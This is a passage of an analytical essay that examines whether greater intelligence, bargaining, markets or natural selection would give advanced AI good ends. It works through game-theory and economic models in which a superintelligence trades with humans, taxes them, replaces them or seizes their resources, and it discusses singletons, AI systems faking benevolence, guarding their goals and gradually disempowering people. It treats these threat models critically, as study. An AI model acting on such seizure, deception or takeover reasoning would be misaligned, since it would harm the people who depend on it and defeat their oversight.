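Selection can remove trivial goals only while there is competition. A machine with a trivial goal might gain power so quickly that it could defeat all its rivals and then stop anyone from building a better machine. AI researchers call an agent with such unchallenged control a singleton. The post treats this possibility as "the real crux".

The post answers that the winner would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats, manage the solar system and control any copies it made. Those tasks require a great deal of intelligence, so the pressure to become more intelligent would continue. The post also questions whether real AI systems, which are messy products of training, could protect their goals perfectly for so long.

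A commenter asked whether keeping control might be easier than this, pointing out that the largest organizations on Earth control a greater share of its resources than they once did. In reply, lumpenspace argued that Rome, the Mongol Khanate and the British Empire dominated much of their worlds but never escaped the pressure to adapt. On this view, a ruler of the whole future would either keep becoming more intelligent or decay, and if it decayed, its parts would start competing again.

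The history of empires is weak evidence of how likely a machine is to fail. Empires had rivals beyond their borders, and their rulers died and left power to people with different aims. A machine could make exact copies of itself and check them for changes, though it might still fail.

The answer also rests on a confusion between needing intelligence and wanting it for its own sake. If keeping control requires more intelligence, a machine that wants paperclips has a good reason to become more intelligent but no reason to stop wanting paperclips. Once it has no rivals, even a goal that drains its resources can survive, because nobody is left to exploit that weakness.

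Taylor finds a related tension in Land's work. Land says that Darwinian selection has no limits that matter to us, but he also describes a form of government that would learn by imitating selection inside itself. She argues that if such a government worked well enough, nobody could gain by leaving it, and it might become a singleton. Evolution learns slowly, and it has already produced minds that can design things much faster than it can.

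The post by lumpenspace lists developments that would count against the argument. One is a singleton locking in a trivial goal before selection can act, which lumpenspace says would make the argument "much less comforting", even if it is correct in the long run. Others include capable models that keep the exact goals of their training as their understanding changes, and agents devoted to intelligence that routinely lose to agents with narrow goals.

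For humans, the order of events matters more than the long-run outcome. If a singleton destroys humanity and loses power a million years later, its fall will not help us. The post also does not promise that we would do better if selection worked from the start. It says that "no love for humans follows" from the argument, and that a real superintelligence might be indifferent to our survival. When a commenter warned that a reflective AI could come to value itself above us, lumpenspace agreed and said the post was not arguing that peaceful coexistence was likely. In the power station example, replacing the paperclip maker with an agent that wants only to think would still leave the hospital without electricity.

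### Is more intelligence a good end?

An accelerationist could accept all this and say that a future full of intelligence would be good even without us. Land comes close to saying this in "Intelligence and the Good". Someone who notices their own stupidity can either accept it or look for a way out, and Land thinks even a confused attempt to become more intelligent is good in itself. The post also rejects the idea that a universe in which humans no longer matter must be worthless. It might contain more understanding and beauty than ours.

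This view is partly right. People value understanding for its own sake, and most parents would be glad if their children understood the world better than they do. But parents usually want other things for their children too. A participant in the discussion who was sympathetic to Land said they might value dogs as much as people if dogs were equally intelligent, but they would not want an AI that tortured people to become more intelligent. So even someone who greatly values intelligence may care about what an agent does with it.

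Also, an agent could become more intelligent in many different ways. One commenter pointed out that there are endless kinds of mathematics to discover and endless ways for a mind to grow. An agent that wants only to become more intelligent needs some other standard to choose among them. According to the post, a superintelligence would prefer "higher capacity for spending stars" to paperclips, but that capacity is of little use to an agent that never finds anything worth using the stars for.

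When asked what makes a future valuable, lumpenspace answered that it contains things that the most intelligent agent available finds interesting. This makes the argument circular, because a future full of whatever that agent wants counts as valuable, whether it wants intelligence or paperclips.

To accept more intelligence as a good enough final goal, a person would have to value it regardless of who has it or what they use it for, and value it more than the people it might replace. To be consistent, they would have to prefer a future in which all humans are dead and a machine that feels nothing becomes more intelligent forever over one in which humans live long, happy lives and learn slowly. Someone could hold this view, but it gives no support to anyone who wants faster AI because it could cure diseases or make people rich.

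## Does intelligence make agents cooperate?

Two agents with completely different goals can still gain by dealing honestly with each other. A machine that makes paperclips needs steel, and the steel's owners would rather sell it than lose it. If the machine can see that a reputation for keeping promises will bring it more steel over the years than a single theft would, it will keep its promises, even though it doesn't care about the people it deals with. If this is true of intelligent agents in general, their final goals matter much less, because intelligence would make almost any of them good to live alongside.

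### The repeated game

Game theorists study this kind of situation with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect (cheat), without knowing what the other will choose. These are one player's payoffs in a common version, and the other player's mirror them:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

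A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two selfish players who meet only once will therefore both defect and score 1 each, when both could have scored 3 by cooperating. More intelligence won't help them, because neither has made a mistake.

They can do better if they play many rounds. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and after that never cooperates again. Call the temptation to defect T = 5, the reward for cooperating R = 3 and the punishment P = 1. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one, so that at δ = 0.9 a payoff in the next round is worth 90% of the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting brings T once and P in every later round, so cooperation is at least as good when

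R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5. A player with δ = 0.9 gets 30 by cooperating and only 14 by defecting.

Intelligence can help here, since a player has to foresee the punishment to be deterred by it. But the formula shows only that cooperation can last once both players expect it. If each expects the other to defect in every round, the best reply is to do the same, so two very intelligent players could defect forever and get only 1 each per round.

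Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, describe cooperation as the process by which agents who depend on each other settle on one of several such outcomes. They argue that a superintelligence is unlikely to be good at this if its developers train it to solve tasks in a world that doesn't react to it. Once people start using such a system, others change their behaviour in response, and the world no longer matches the one it was trained for. A navigation app that sends every driver down the same quiet road has this problem on a small scale. They call for a different kind of research, but they don't prove that a very capable task solver couldn't learn to cooperate later.

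A player may also get away with cheating. Suppose that a player with δ = 0.9 defects in every round, and that the other notices each time with probability *d* and then punishes it forever. The value *V* of cheating is given by

*V* = 5 + 0.9[(1 − *d*)*V* + 10*d*],

where 10 is the value of getting 1 in every round from then on. Cheating beats the 30 from cooperating if *d* is less than 1/9, or about 11%. People who deal with a machine much more intelligent than they are may not catch it even that often.

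### When one side can take what it wants

Both players in the prisoner's dilemma have the same power to hurt each other. Suppose instead that a strong party can either trade with a weak one or seize what it has. Trade brings the strong party 3 per round. Seizure brings it 4 per round, after a one-off loss of *c*. If the strong party values each round at 0.9 times the one before, trade is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and seizure is worth 40 − *c*. It will trade only if *c* is more than 10.

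The cost *c* includes whatever the strong party expects to lose in the fight. If it has a 50% chance of losing equipment worth 30, its expected loss is 15, and it trades. If it becomes more capable and the chance falls to 10%, its expected loss is 3, and it seizes everything. It has become more intelligent without changing its goal and now treats its neighbour worse. Other parts of *c*, such as the cost of guarding what it has taken and learning to run it, also shrink as the gap between the two parties widens.

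Patience encouraged cooperation in the repeated game, but here it has the opposite effect:

| Weight on the next round | Value of trade | Value of seizure before its cost | Trades only if *c* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 400 | 100 |

A patient machine has more time to enjoy what it seizes, so a larger cost is needed to deter it.

This example assumes that seizure keeps bringing in 4 per round. The economist Henry Thompson thinks that a machine that took everything would soon have less to take. His paper *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. If humans can punish theft without giving up too much, the superintelligence buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move some of their production to a rival machine's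 territory, the superintelligence takes less so that they will stay. This protection fails if the machines collude.

If humans can neither punish the machine nor leave, it has to consider how much they will produce. In an example with invented figures, stealing everything brings it 10 in the first year but only 2 a year afterwards, because people stop making zinc they expect to lose. Taking a moderate share brings it 4 every year. With a weight of 0.9 on the next year, the moderate share is worth 40 and stealing everything is worth 10 + 18 = 28. The machine prefers the moderate share if that weight is at least (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. This condition, which is Thompson's, has the same form as the one in the prisoner's dilemma. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan, and warns that developers who deliberately make AI short-sighted may encourage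 it to plunder.

Even a machine with only one chance to steal might not take it. Humans could produce just enough zinc for themselves, leaving almost nothing worth stealing, and the machine might then pay in advance for more. In the model, the machine can't take the payment back afterwards, though a machine that nobody can punish presumably could.

Thompson gives a good reason to doubt that a powerful machine with bad goals would automatically destroy us, but the model leaves out the possibility of the machine replacing us. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even a party who is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to others. The machine might design spacecraft and leave zinc production to humans. However, humans need land and energy to live. Suppose the people on a piece of farmland produce zinc worth 4 a year to the machine, while robots on the same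 land would produce 40. The machine may gain from trading with those people while they are there, but it would gain more by removing them and giving the land to robots.

The outcomes in which humans survive may also be bad. In the version where people can't leave, the machine never trades with them, because it gains more by taxing them. Thompson calls the machine a "rational autocrat" and accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, since a patient slave-owner leaves people enough to stay productive. This outcome falls far short of the abundance that Tan and others promise.

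### Good behaviour and good values

In all these examples, an agent behaves well because it gets something in return. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep his customers may cheat a tourist he will never see again. For cooperation to produce good values, the agent would have to keep treating others well even when it no longer benefits.

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways intelligence could lead to benevolence. An agent might treat humans well because doing so is directly useful to it. It might become lastingly disposed to benevolence. Or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman argue that each pathway is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless people deliberately design for it and the right conditions are in place.

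LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a reference page that Fox helped to edit, says that benevolence is useful to an AI only while humans have roughly as much power as it does, because a much more intelligent machine won't care about the rewards and punishments they can offer. The seizure example shows the same reasoning. "Roughly" has to be read broadly, though, since a weaker party can deter a stronger one if it can still do enough damage.

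The second pathway depends on how well others can see an agent's motives. People often try to show that they are truly altruistic so that others will cooperate with them, and the surest way to seem trustworthy may be to become trustworthy. But an agent that can convincingly fake benevolence gets the same benefit.

As for the third, people do sometimes start helping others for a reward and end up caring about them. LessWrong credits Immanuel Kant with describing this shift, but considers it unlikely in a powerful AI because the AI would protect its current goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder. This reply depends on the argument that agents keep their goals stable, which fails for some kinds of agents. But even if an AI's goals did change, they wouldn't necessarily become kinder.

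In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), Lincoln Cannon (not Müller's co-author) responds to a talk Fox gave on the subject. Fox had used people's treatment of horses to show that being useful gives an animal little protection. Cannon points to the growing animal rights movement, in which people defend creatures that can't reward or punish them. Their concern doesn't depend on power, but they already cared about suffering, which a machine might not.

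Cannon also asks whether a machine that destroyed the conditions for its own success would be superintelligent. A machine that wanted to make money, for example, would defeat itself by wiping out the economy. This argument works for money but not for a goal like making paperclips, which doesn't require customers. Cannon still agrees with Fox that developers should not rely on benevolence emerging by itself.

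### Gauthier's morality by agreement

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known attempt to derive morality from self-interest. He argued that rational people who care only about their own interests would agree to limits on how they pursue them, and would have reason to keep the agreement even when breaking it would benefit them more. He called such a person a constrained maximizer, who keeps a fair agreement with anyone she expects to keep it too and refuses to cooperate with cheats.

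This could work even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose everyone else is a constrained maximizer and can recognize others of the same kind. If you are one too, you get 3. If you are a cheat and they spot you with probability *p*, you get 1 when they do and 5 when they don't, or 5 − 4*p* on average. Being a constrained maximizer is therefore better if *p* is more than 0.5. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning that others can see their dispositions fairly well, though not perfectly. People might hardly be able to see an advanced machine's disposition at all, even if it could easily see theirs.

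Gauthier also had to say what the agreement would be. In his theory, each side first claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than it would be without a deal. They then choose the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible, with each concession measured as a share of what that side stood to gain. If a machine could produce 90 by itself, humans could produce nothing without it, and together they could produce 100, then the machine can claim 100 and the humans 10. They settle on 95 for the machine and 5 for the humans, so each gives up half of its possible gain.

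If the machine improves until it can produce 100 alone, there is nothing left to bargain over, and the humans get 0. Gauthier accepted that his theory likewise doesn't protect animals or people with severe disabilities from birth, because they can't contribute to a mutually beneficial agreement. Many philosophers think this shows that he had not explained morality. The theory may still correctly predict how a selfish superintelligence would behave, and then humans could end up among those with nothing to offer.

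Gauthier tried to limit this by ruling out bargains that start from theft or coercion. He argued that people who had been robbed would have no reason to keep such a bargain willingly. This gives a strong party a reason for restraint if it needs their willing help, but not if it can do without them or force them to work.

Sekatskaya hopes that cooperation could give AI systems a moral sense, as it may have done for humans. She argues that any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, just as sharks and dolphins independently evolved streamlined bodies. She adds that cooperation has to remain mutually beneficial. She also acknowledges that an AI could delete its moral sense far more easily than humans could rewire their brains, but she answers that an agent that truly identifies with its values would refuse to delete them, much as Gandhi would refuse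 a pill that made him want to kill.

Sekatskaya thinks AI systems will identify with our values only if we also give them rights, and she proposes a social contract between humans and machines. Such a contract might well work better than threats while each side needs the other. But she also argues that humans can't indefinitely keep their leverage over systems that surpass them. Once they lose it, self-interest alone would no longer hold the machines to the contract, so it would have to rest on values the machines already had.

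### Moral trade and threats

Agents that do have enough power to bargain could achieve a lot without agreeing on values. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss such deals in their essay for Forethought. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering. Both then think the world is better, though neither has changed their values.

The gains from cooperation could be enormous if people settle other galaxies. One group might want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and another might want as much happiness as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, so each gets nearly everything it wants. Groups could also share resources. For instance, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society whose members have both. Superintelligent advisers might find many such deals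 and write contracts that nobody could break.

Some groups would gain much less from bargaining. Two religious groups that both want to devote everything to worship, but of different gods, may have little to offer each other. Either might find it easier to bargain with environmentalists. Deals are also hard to reach when each side wants as much as possible of its own very specific good. A small minority can bargain only if it has some power to start with. A dictator has little need to trade with it, and a majority could ban what the minority values most.

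The ability to bargain also makes threats possible. Suppose that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless he gives her money. If carrying out the threat would cost her $1 and be as bad for him as losing $100, he may pay her $50 to prevent it. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed, even though nobody hurt any animals. His concern for animals made him a target, and people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves.

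Greater intelligence could make this worse. An unbreakable contract is useful for trade, but Alice could use the same technology to bind herself to carry out her threat. If Bob had already bound himself never to give in, she might have to follow through.

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that, on many moral views, using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of an otherwise good future. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 99% of resources went to good things and 1% to carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats did 100 times as much harm as each other unit did good, the total would be 99 − 100 = −1. Moorhouse and MacAskill have not studied the problem in depth, and little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. A legal system might prevent threats, but they aren't sure that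 groups with different values would agree to one or that it would last.

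## Do markets and natural selection find good ends?

Accelerationists who rely on selection hope that competition rewards good conduct. If honest firms grow faster than dishonest ones, for example, they will eventually own most of the capital, even if no firm changes how it does business. Jezos and bayeslord give the fullest version of this argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts with the physics of heat and ends with a case for free markets.

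### From energy to markets

The argument has five steps:

1. Matter rearranges itself to capture energy from its surroundings. Jezos and bayeslord take this from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the process dissipative adaptation. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless.
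2. Life is a case of this, because more organisms use up free energy faster. Evolution is a case of it too.
3. Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation. It lets organisms find patterns that help them get resources.
4. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many people. They compete, and resources go to those that are useful to civilization. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence.
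5. Open competition finds "utility" better than central control does, so people should help the process along.

The word "utility" connects these steps, but its meaning changes along the way:

| Claim | What "utility" has to mean |
|---|---|
| Matter extracts "energy and utility" from its environment | Usable energy, or anything else that helps a structure last and copy itself |
| Resources go to firms that have utility to civilization | Profit, since investors put their money into firms that they expect to make more of it |
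| A free market will find how to extract utility from a new technology | Profit again, or the satisfaction of buyers' preferences |
| Over-regulation slows progress towards "higher utility technologies" | Moral value, or the delay would be nothing to regret |

A litre of petrol shows how these meanings differ. Whether an ambulance driver or an arsonist buys it, the petrol contains the same energy, the filling station makes the same profit, and the buyer gets what they want. Only the moral value differs, and neither the energy nor the price reflects it.

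Near the start, the *Notes* says that life converts free energy to entropy. By the end, it says that great civilizations convert free energy to utility. These are very different, since even a bonfire converts free energy to entropy. To connect the two claims, Jezos and bayeslord would have to show that whatever captures energy best also makes a profit, that whatever makes a profit gives people what they want, and that what people want is good.

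### What England's theory shows

England's theory is about matter that loses heat to its surroundings while an outside force keeps doing work on it. A child on a swing absorbs more energy if someone pushes in time with the swing. Likewise, some arrangements of particles absorb more work than others from a force that rises and falls. The extra energy can carry the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement. If they then lose that energy as heat, they are unlikely to go back. In this way, particles can come to look well suited to the force even if nothing in the system copies itself.

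Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compare two arrangements, A and B, that such a system might reach in a given time. Under some simplifying assumptions, they find that

ln(P<sub>A</sub>/P<sub>B</sub>) = ΔS + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

where P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities of reaching A and B, and each Δ is A's value minus B's. The four quantities are:

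- *S*, which is larger if more microscopic states count as that arrangement. Disorder is favoured, as usual.
- *R*, which is larger if the system could more easily return to where it started. High barriers make an arrangement hard to leave, but also hard to reach.
- Ψ, the average heat the system gives off on the way.
- Φ, which is larger if that amount of heat varies a lot from one path to another.

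Suppose the first two differences are zero. On the way to A, the system gives off 10 units of heat on average, but the amount varies so much that Φ is 9. On the way to B, it gives off 6 units on average, and the amount varies so little that Φ is 1. Then ln(P<sub>A</sub>/P<sub>B</sub>) = 4 − 8 = −4, so the system is about 55 times as likely to reach B as A, even though it dissipates less on the way to B. Perunov and colleagues say they do not predict that maximizing average dissipation alone is a likely outcome.

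They also give a contrived example in which the more dissipative outcome does win. A particle sits between two barriers of equal height. The left barrier then starts to rise and fall rapidly, and the energy of the place behind it moves with it, so getting back to the middle stays equally hard from either side. If the barriers' normal height is ten times the typical energy of thermal motion, the particle hops left about 27 times as often as right. Hops to the left usually give off heat, and hops to the right give off none.

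The theory therefore favours reliable dissipation if everything else is equal. Jezos and bayeslord leave out this condition, which rarely holds in the real world.

### What physicists dispute

The mathematics is less controversial than its application. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) describes a simulation by England and Jordan Horowitz of 25 chemicals, in which outside energy boosted some reactions. The mixture often settled into an ordinary equilibrium, but it reached rare states of extreme energy use four times as often as expected. England told the magazine he was not claiming that the result explained much about biological systems or where life came from. Eugene Shakhnovich, a chemist who had once supervised him, called any claims about biology "pure and shameless speculations".

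Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls the link between the equations and physical systems "still somewhat controversial". A path that absorbs work is more likely than the same path in reverse, but some other path may be more likely than either. Marsh also cites a simulation by England and two colleagues in which the final states were worse at absorbing work than the earlier ones. Goettems, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism*, still describe dissipative adaptation as a hypothesis and note that the resulting structures may be especially good at either absorbing work or avoiding it.

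Living things don't always work better when they dissipate more energy, either. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) models kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and is powered by ATP. As the ATP concentration rose from 1 to 10 millimolar, the modelled kinesin kept dissipating more energy, but its efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell.

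The step from dissipation to intelligence is weaker still. The physicist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that England's account covers Jupiter's Great Red Spot. That storm has dissipated energy for at least 300 years without becoming intelligent. Walker thinks a theory of life must also explain how living things use information.

The *Notes* apply the theory to the whole universe, where its assumptions fail. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, points out that the theory requires an outside source of work, and the universe has no known source of this kind. The Earth does have one, the Sun, but a lifeless Earth would also turn sunlight into heat, so the total heat given off does little to explain why there is life here. The post adds that throwing nutrients into a black hole produces more entropy than letting bacteria multiply on them. If the universe does have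 a "will" to maximize entropy, feeding black holes would satisfy it better than building civilizations.

Even if physics did favour intelligent civilizations, people would still need a reason to want that outcome, just as they would if Land were right about who will win. A reader of the *Notes* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body return its nutrients to the soil. According to a participant in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters reply that anyone who fights the universe will lose, but the fact that everyone will die eventually is no reason to die sooner. Even a supporter can doubt the physics and keep the conclusion. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) endorses following the "will of the universe" but expects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

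### Fisher's theorem

Jezos and bayeslord have a second scientific argument, which doesn't depend on England. They say that markets with more variety adapt faster, citing a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In modern terms, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection is that selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, counting only the part that offspring reliably inherit. Fitness means roughly how many surviving offspring an organism has. Variety that comes from luck doesn't count, so a market in which firms succeed and fail at random gains nothing from its variety.

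The theorem covers only the direct effect of selection, with the environment held fixed. Average fitness can still fall if the winners make the environment worse for everyone. Suppose a population plays the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of cooperation, and higher payoffs mean more offspring. If 90% always cooperate and 10% always defect, cooperators average 2.7 (0.9 × 3) and defectors average 4.6 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1), so defectors spread. The population's average payoff falls from 2.89 to 1, when only defectors are left. Selection favoured the fitter type at every stage, consistent with the theorem, but each new defector lowered the payoffs of the rest.

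Even when average fitness rises, fitness isn't moral value. Bacteria that resist antibiotics are fitter than those that don't, and patients are worse off for it. The theorem does support the claim that suppressing all variety makes a population slow to adapt, but which traits spread depends on the environment.

### Hayek on prices

The best argument in the *Notes* is economic. Jezos and bayeslord write that regulators use simple models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe. Information gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top spreads to everything below. Even a state that watched everyone could not steer the economy well, because no human could understand a model detailed enough to do it.

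The economist Friedrich Hayek made a stronger version of this argument in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the knowledge an economy needs does not exist in any one place. A shipper knows which boat will sail half empty next week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Much of this knowledge changes daily, and people often cannot put it into words, so they couldn't send it to a planning office.

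Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to other metals without having to know about the mine. Firms that can easily do without tin give it up first, and those that badly need it pay more, though no official has ranked them. The higher price also gives each firm a reason to act, which a planner's memo might not. When someone finds a new source of tin, the price falls and manufacturers use more of it again.

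This is a very good argument, and the chronic shortages in the Soviet Union's planned economy support it. It applies especially to new technology, because no regulator can know in advance everything people will use it for. A government that tried to approve each use of AI separately would probably stop many good ones.

But Hayek's argument is about means. He assumed that individuals already have their own ends and asked how a society could best use its resources to serve them. The price system coordinates the work of thousands of strangers to supply what people want, even if what they want is cruel or foolish. It helps an arsonist get petrol as efficiently as it helps an ambulance driver. Markets can help people find out what they like, and advertisers can change what they want, but nothing in Hayek's account implies that these changes are improvements.

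The price system also gives more weight to the ends of people with more money. Suppose only one dose of a medicine is left. A rich man would pay $500 to cure a mild rash, while a poor woman has only $20 to cure her child's dangerous fever. The medicine goes to the rich man. The price accurately combines what the two are willing to pay, but it does not measure how much each needs the medicine.

Some effects don't influence the price. If a factory turns off its filters and people in the town fall ill, neither the factory nor its customers pay for the illness. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal. A market can waste enormous resources this way, even measured by what people are willing to pay, because the townspeople might have paid far more for clean air than the filters cost.

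Many of those affected by markets can't pay. Chickens can't buy larger cages, and people born in 2150 can't bid for resources that people use up today. Digital minds, if any can suffer, might themselves be property. The welfare of all these groups affects prices only if someone with money already cares about them. Markets can pass that concern on to producers, as when shoppers pay more for free-range eggs, but they can't create it if nobody has it.

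### When careless firms grow faster

A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks that the dispute over e/acc comes down to whether one believes in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets". A simple model shows what this belief requires. Suppose that firms are either careful or careless. Careless firms save money by skipping safety tests and dumping their waste, and reinvest what they save. They start with 1% of all capital and grow by 20% a year, while careful firms grow by 10%. The two groups have equal capital after *t* years, where

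1 × 1.2<sup>*t*</sup> = 99 × 1.1<sup>*t*</sup>, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 53.

After 20 years, careless firms own only about 5% of the capital, and most people would see little cause for alarm. After 100 years, they own about 98%, even though no firm has become worse and nobody has chosen this result. The average growth rate has risen from 10.1% to almost 20%, so the population of firms is much fitter by Fisher's measure.

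These figures are invented, and careless firms do not always grow faster. An airline whose planes crash loses its passengers. Carelessness pays when the harm is hard to see, comes late or falls on people who aren't customers. Even then, laws and buyers can change the growth rates:

| Change | Careless firms grow by | Careful firms grow by | Years until they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 53 |
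| A yearly charge of 5% of a careless firm's capital | 15% | 10% | 103 |
| Buyers pay extra for careful firms' products | 20% | 15% | 108 |
| A yearly charge of 10% | 10% | 10% | Never (careless firms stay at 1%) |
| A yearly charge of 12% | 8% | 10% | Never (careless firms shrink) |

A charge that removes only part of careless firms' advantage just delays the result, because the rest keeps compounding. The charge could be a pollution tax, a fine or damages that courts award to victims. Officials also have to catch the firms. If they catch a careless firm only one year in four, the fine must be 40% of its capital to average 10% a year. Buyers can have the same effect, but only if they can tell which firms are careful, which honest labels help with, and if they mind enough to pay more and can shop elsewhere. Firms may also move to countries without such laws, so governments may have to act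 together.

Market optimists can fairly say that this is how successful economies already work. Few of them want markets without courts or property rights, and many economists support taxing pollution. Markets also helped to make some countries rich, and people in those countries have often demanded cleaner air once they could afford it. Optimists can add that regulators have ends of their own. An official may protect an established firm from competitors in return for a job there later, so a law meant to stop careless firms could keep out new ones instead.

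These answers are good reasons to use markets and to write laws carefully. However, in each case someone already wanted clean air or safe products, and used a law or their own money to make carefulness profitable. Competition then spread good ends that people already had. An e/acc supporter might reply that selection works on cultures too, so the values behind such laws have also survived competition. But some cultures have grown by conquering and enslaving their neighbours. A value's survival shows that it helped its holders last or spread, and bad values can do that too.

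### Moloch

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known reply to Land on this subject, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is a god to whom people sacrificed their children, and Alexander borrows the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He uses it for any competition in which people sacrifice things they value to keep up, until everyone has sacrificed them and nobody is ahead.

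One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. If all of them pollute, each loses the full $1,000. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The rest have a reason to follow him, and any who refuse will have less money to expand. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the farmers all end up polluting and earning nothing, even though they can all foresee it.

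Alexander agrees with much of Land's description. Both think unlimited competition would eventually eliminate whatever doesn't help its owner compete, including art, love and perhaps consciousness. But Land treats the process as a power that people can only obey, while Alexander sees no reason to side with something that would destroy everything he cares about.

Alexander lists four things that have kept competition from going this far. Sometimes there are more resources than anyone needs. People also have physical limits, so a slave-owner can't work his slaves without food or rest. Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. And people can coordinate, for instance through a law that makes every farm use its filter. He fears that technology will weaken the first three. For example, machines that need no rest would remove one of the physical limits.

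His own solution is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and stops the competition from destroying them. An accelerationist may reasonably object that this is central control on the largest possible scale, with all the problems that Hayek described. It also requires someone to give an AI good values first. The economist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) offers a more modest hope. It describes villages that shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. The users set limits, watched one another and punished cheats. Other groups in the book failed, and the successful ones were mostly small communities whose members expected to go on living together. AI companies in rival countries would find this kind of cooperation harder.

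### When markets no longer need workers

Markets have served most people fairly well partly because firms need them as workers as well as customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could end this dependence without any machine rebelling or deceiving anyone. Firms would replace workers with AI one job at a time, because those that did would have lower costs. People would lose their wages and their power to strike.

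Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to owners. Firms that want to grow have to attend closely to what workers buy. Then AI takes over most jobs, output triples to 300, and wages fall to 5. Workers' share of income has dropped from 60% to less than 2%. Prices still work as Hayek described, but they now direct almost all production towards what the owners want. If firms run by AI mostly trade with one another, human buyers of any kind may matter less and less.

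Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. Some states that live on oil revenue have given their citizens little say. If machines produced the revenue and did the fighting, more governments could do without popular support. Each system could also weaken people's influence over the others. Companies with most of the money could lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws would make it harder for people to regain their influence.

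Market optimists reply that human labour may keep its value, because people will want human nurses and musicians, or because machines will be too valuable in some jobs to be used for all of them. If it doesn't, people can still own the machines. In the example, a 20% tax on everything except wages would raise 59 units, a little more than the 55 that workers lost in wages, and each unit might buy more because AI has made goods cheaper. People who lived on such payments could still vote and shop, and firms would compete for their money as before.

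This could work, but it depends on people keeping enough political power to collect the tax after they have lost their power as workers. Norway has managed something similar. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. Many countries whose institutions were weaker when they found oil have done much worse.

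## Evidence from people and from AI models

The arguments so far are about what intelligent agents could do, or would have reason to do. We can also look at how intelligent people and AI models behave. This evidence bears mainly on the claim that intelligence *usually* goes with good ends. It can reveal a correlation between intelligence and good behaviour in the minds observed so far, but it can't show that intelligence *necessarily* brings good ends. A pattern found in humans or today's models also might not hold in a machine far more capable than either.

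Even a strong correlation between intelligence and good values wouldn't show that intelligence was the cause. Intelligent people have often had better schools and richer parents, and developers usually train their most capable AI models more carefully than their older ones.

### Education and the Nazis

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a blog post from March 2023, Scott Aaronson uses history to argue against the orthogonality thesis. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but thinks that great intelligence is rarely combined with such goals unless someone deliberately combines them. He jokingly calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, widening their empathy and leading to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

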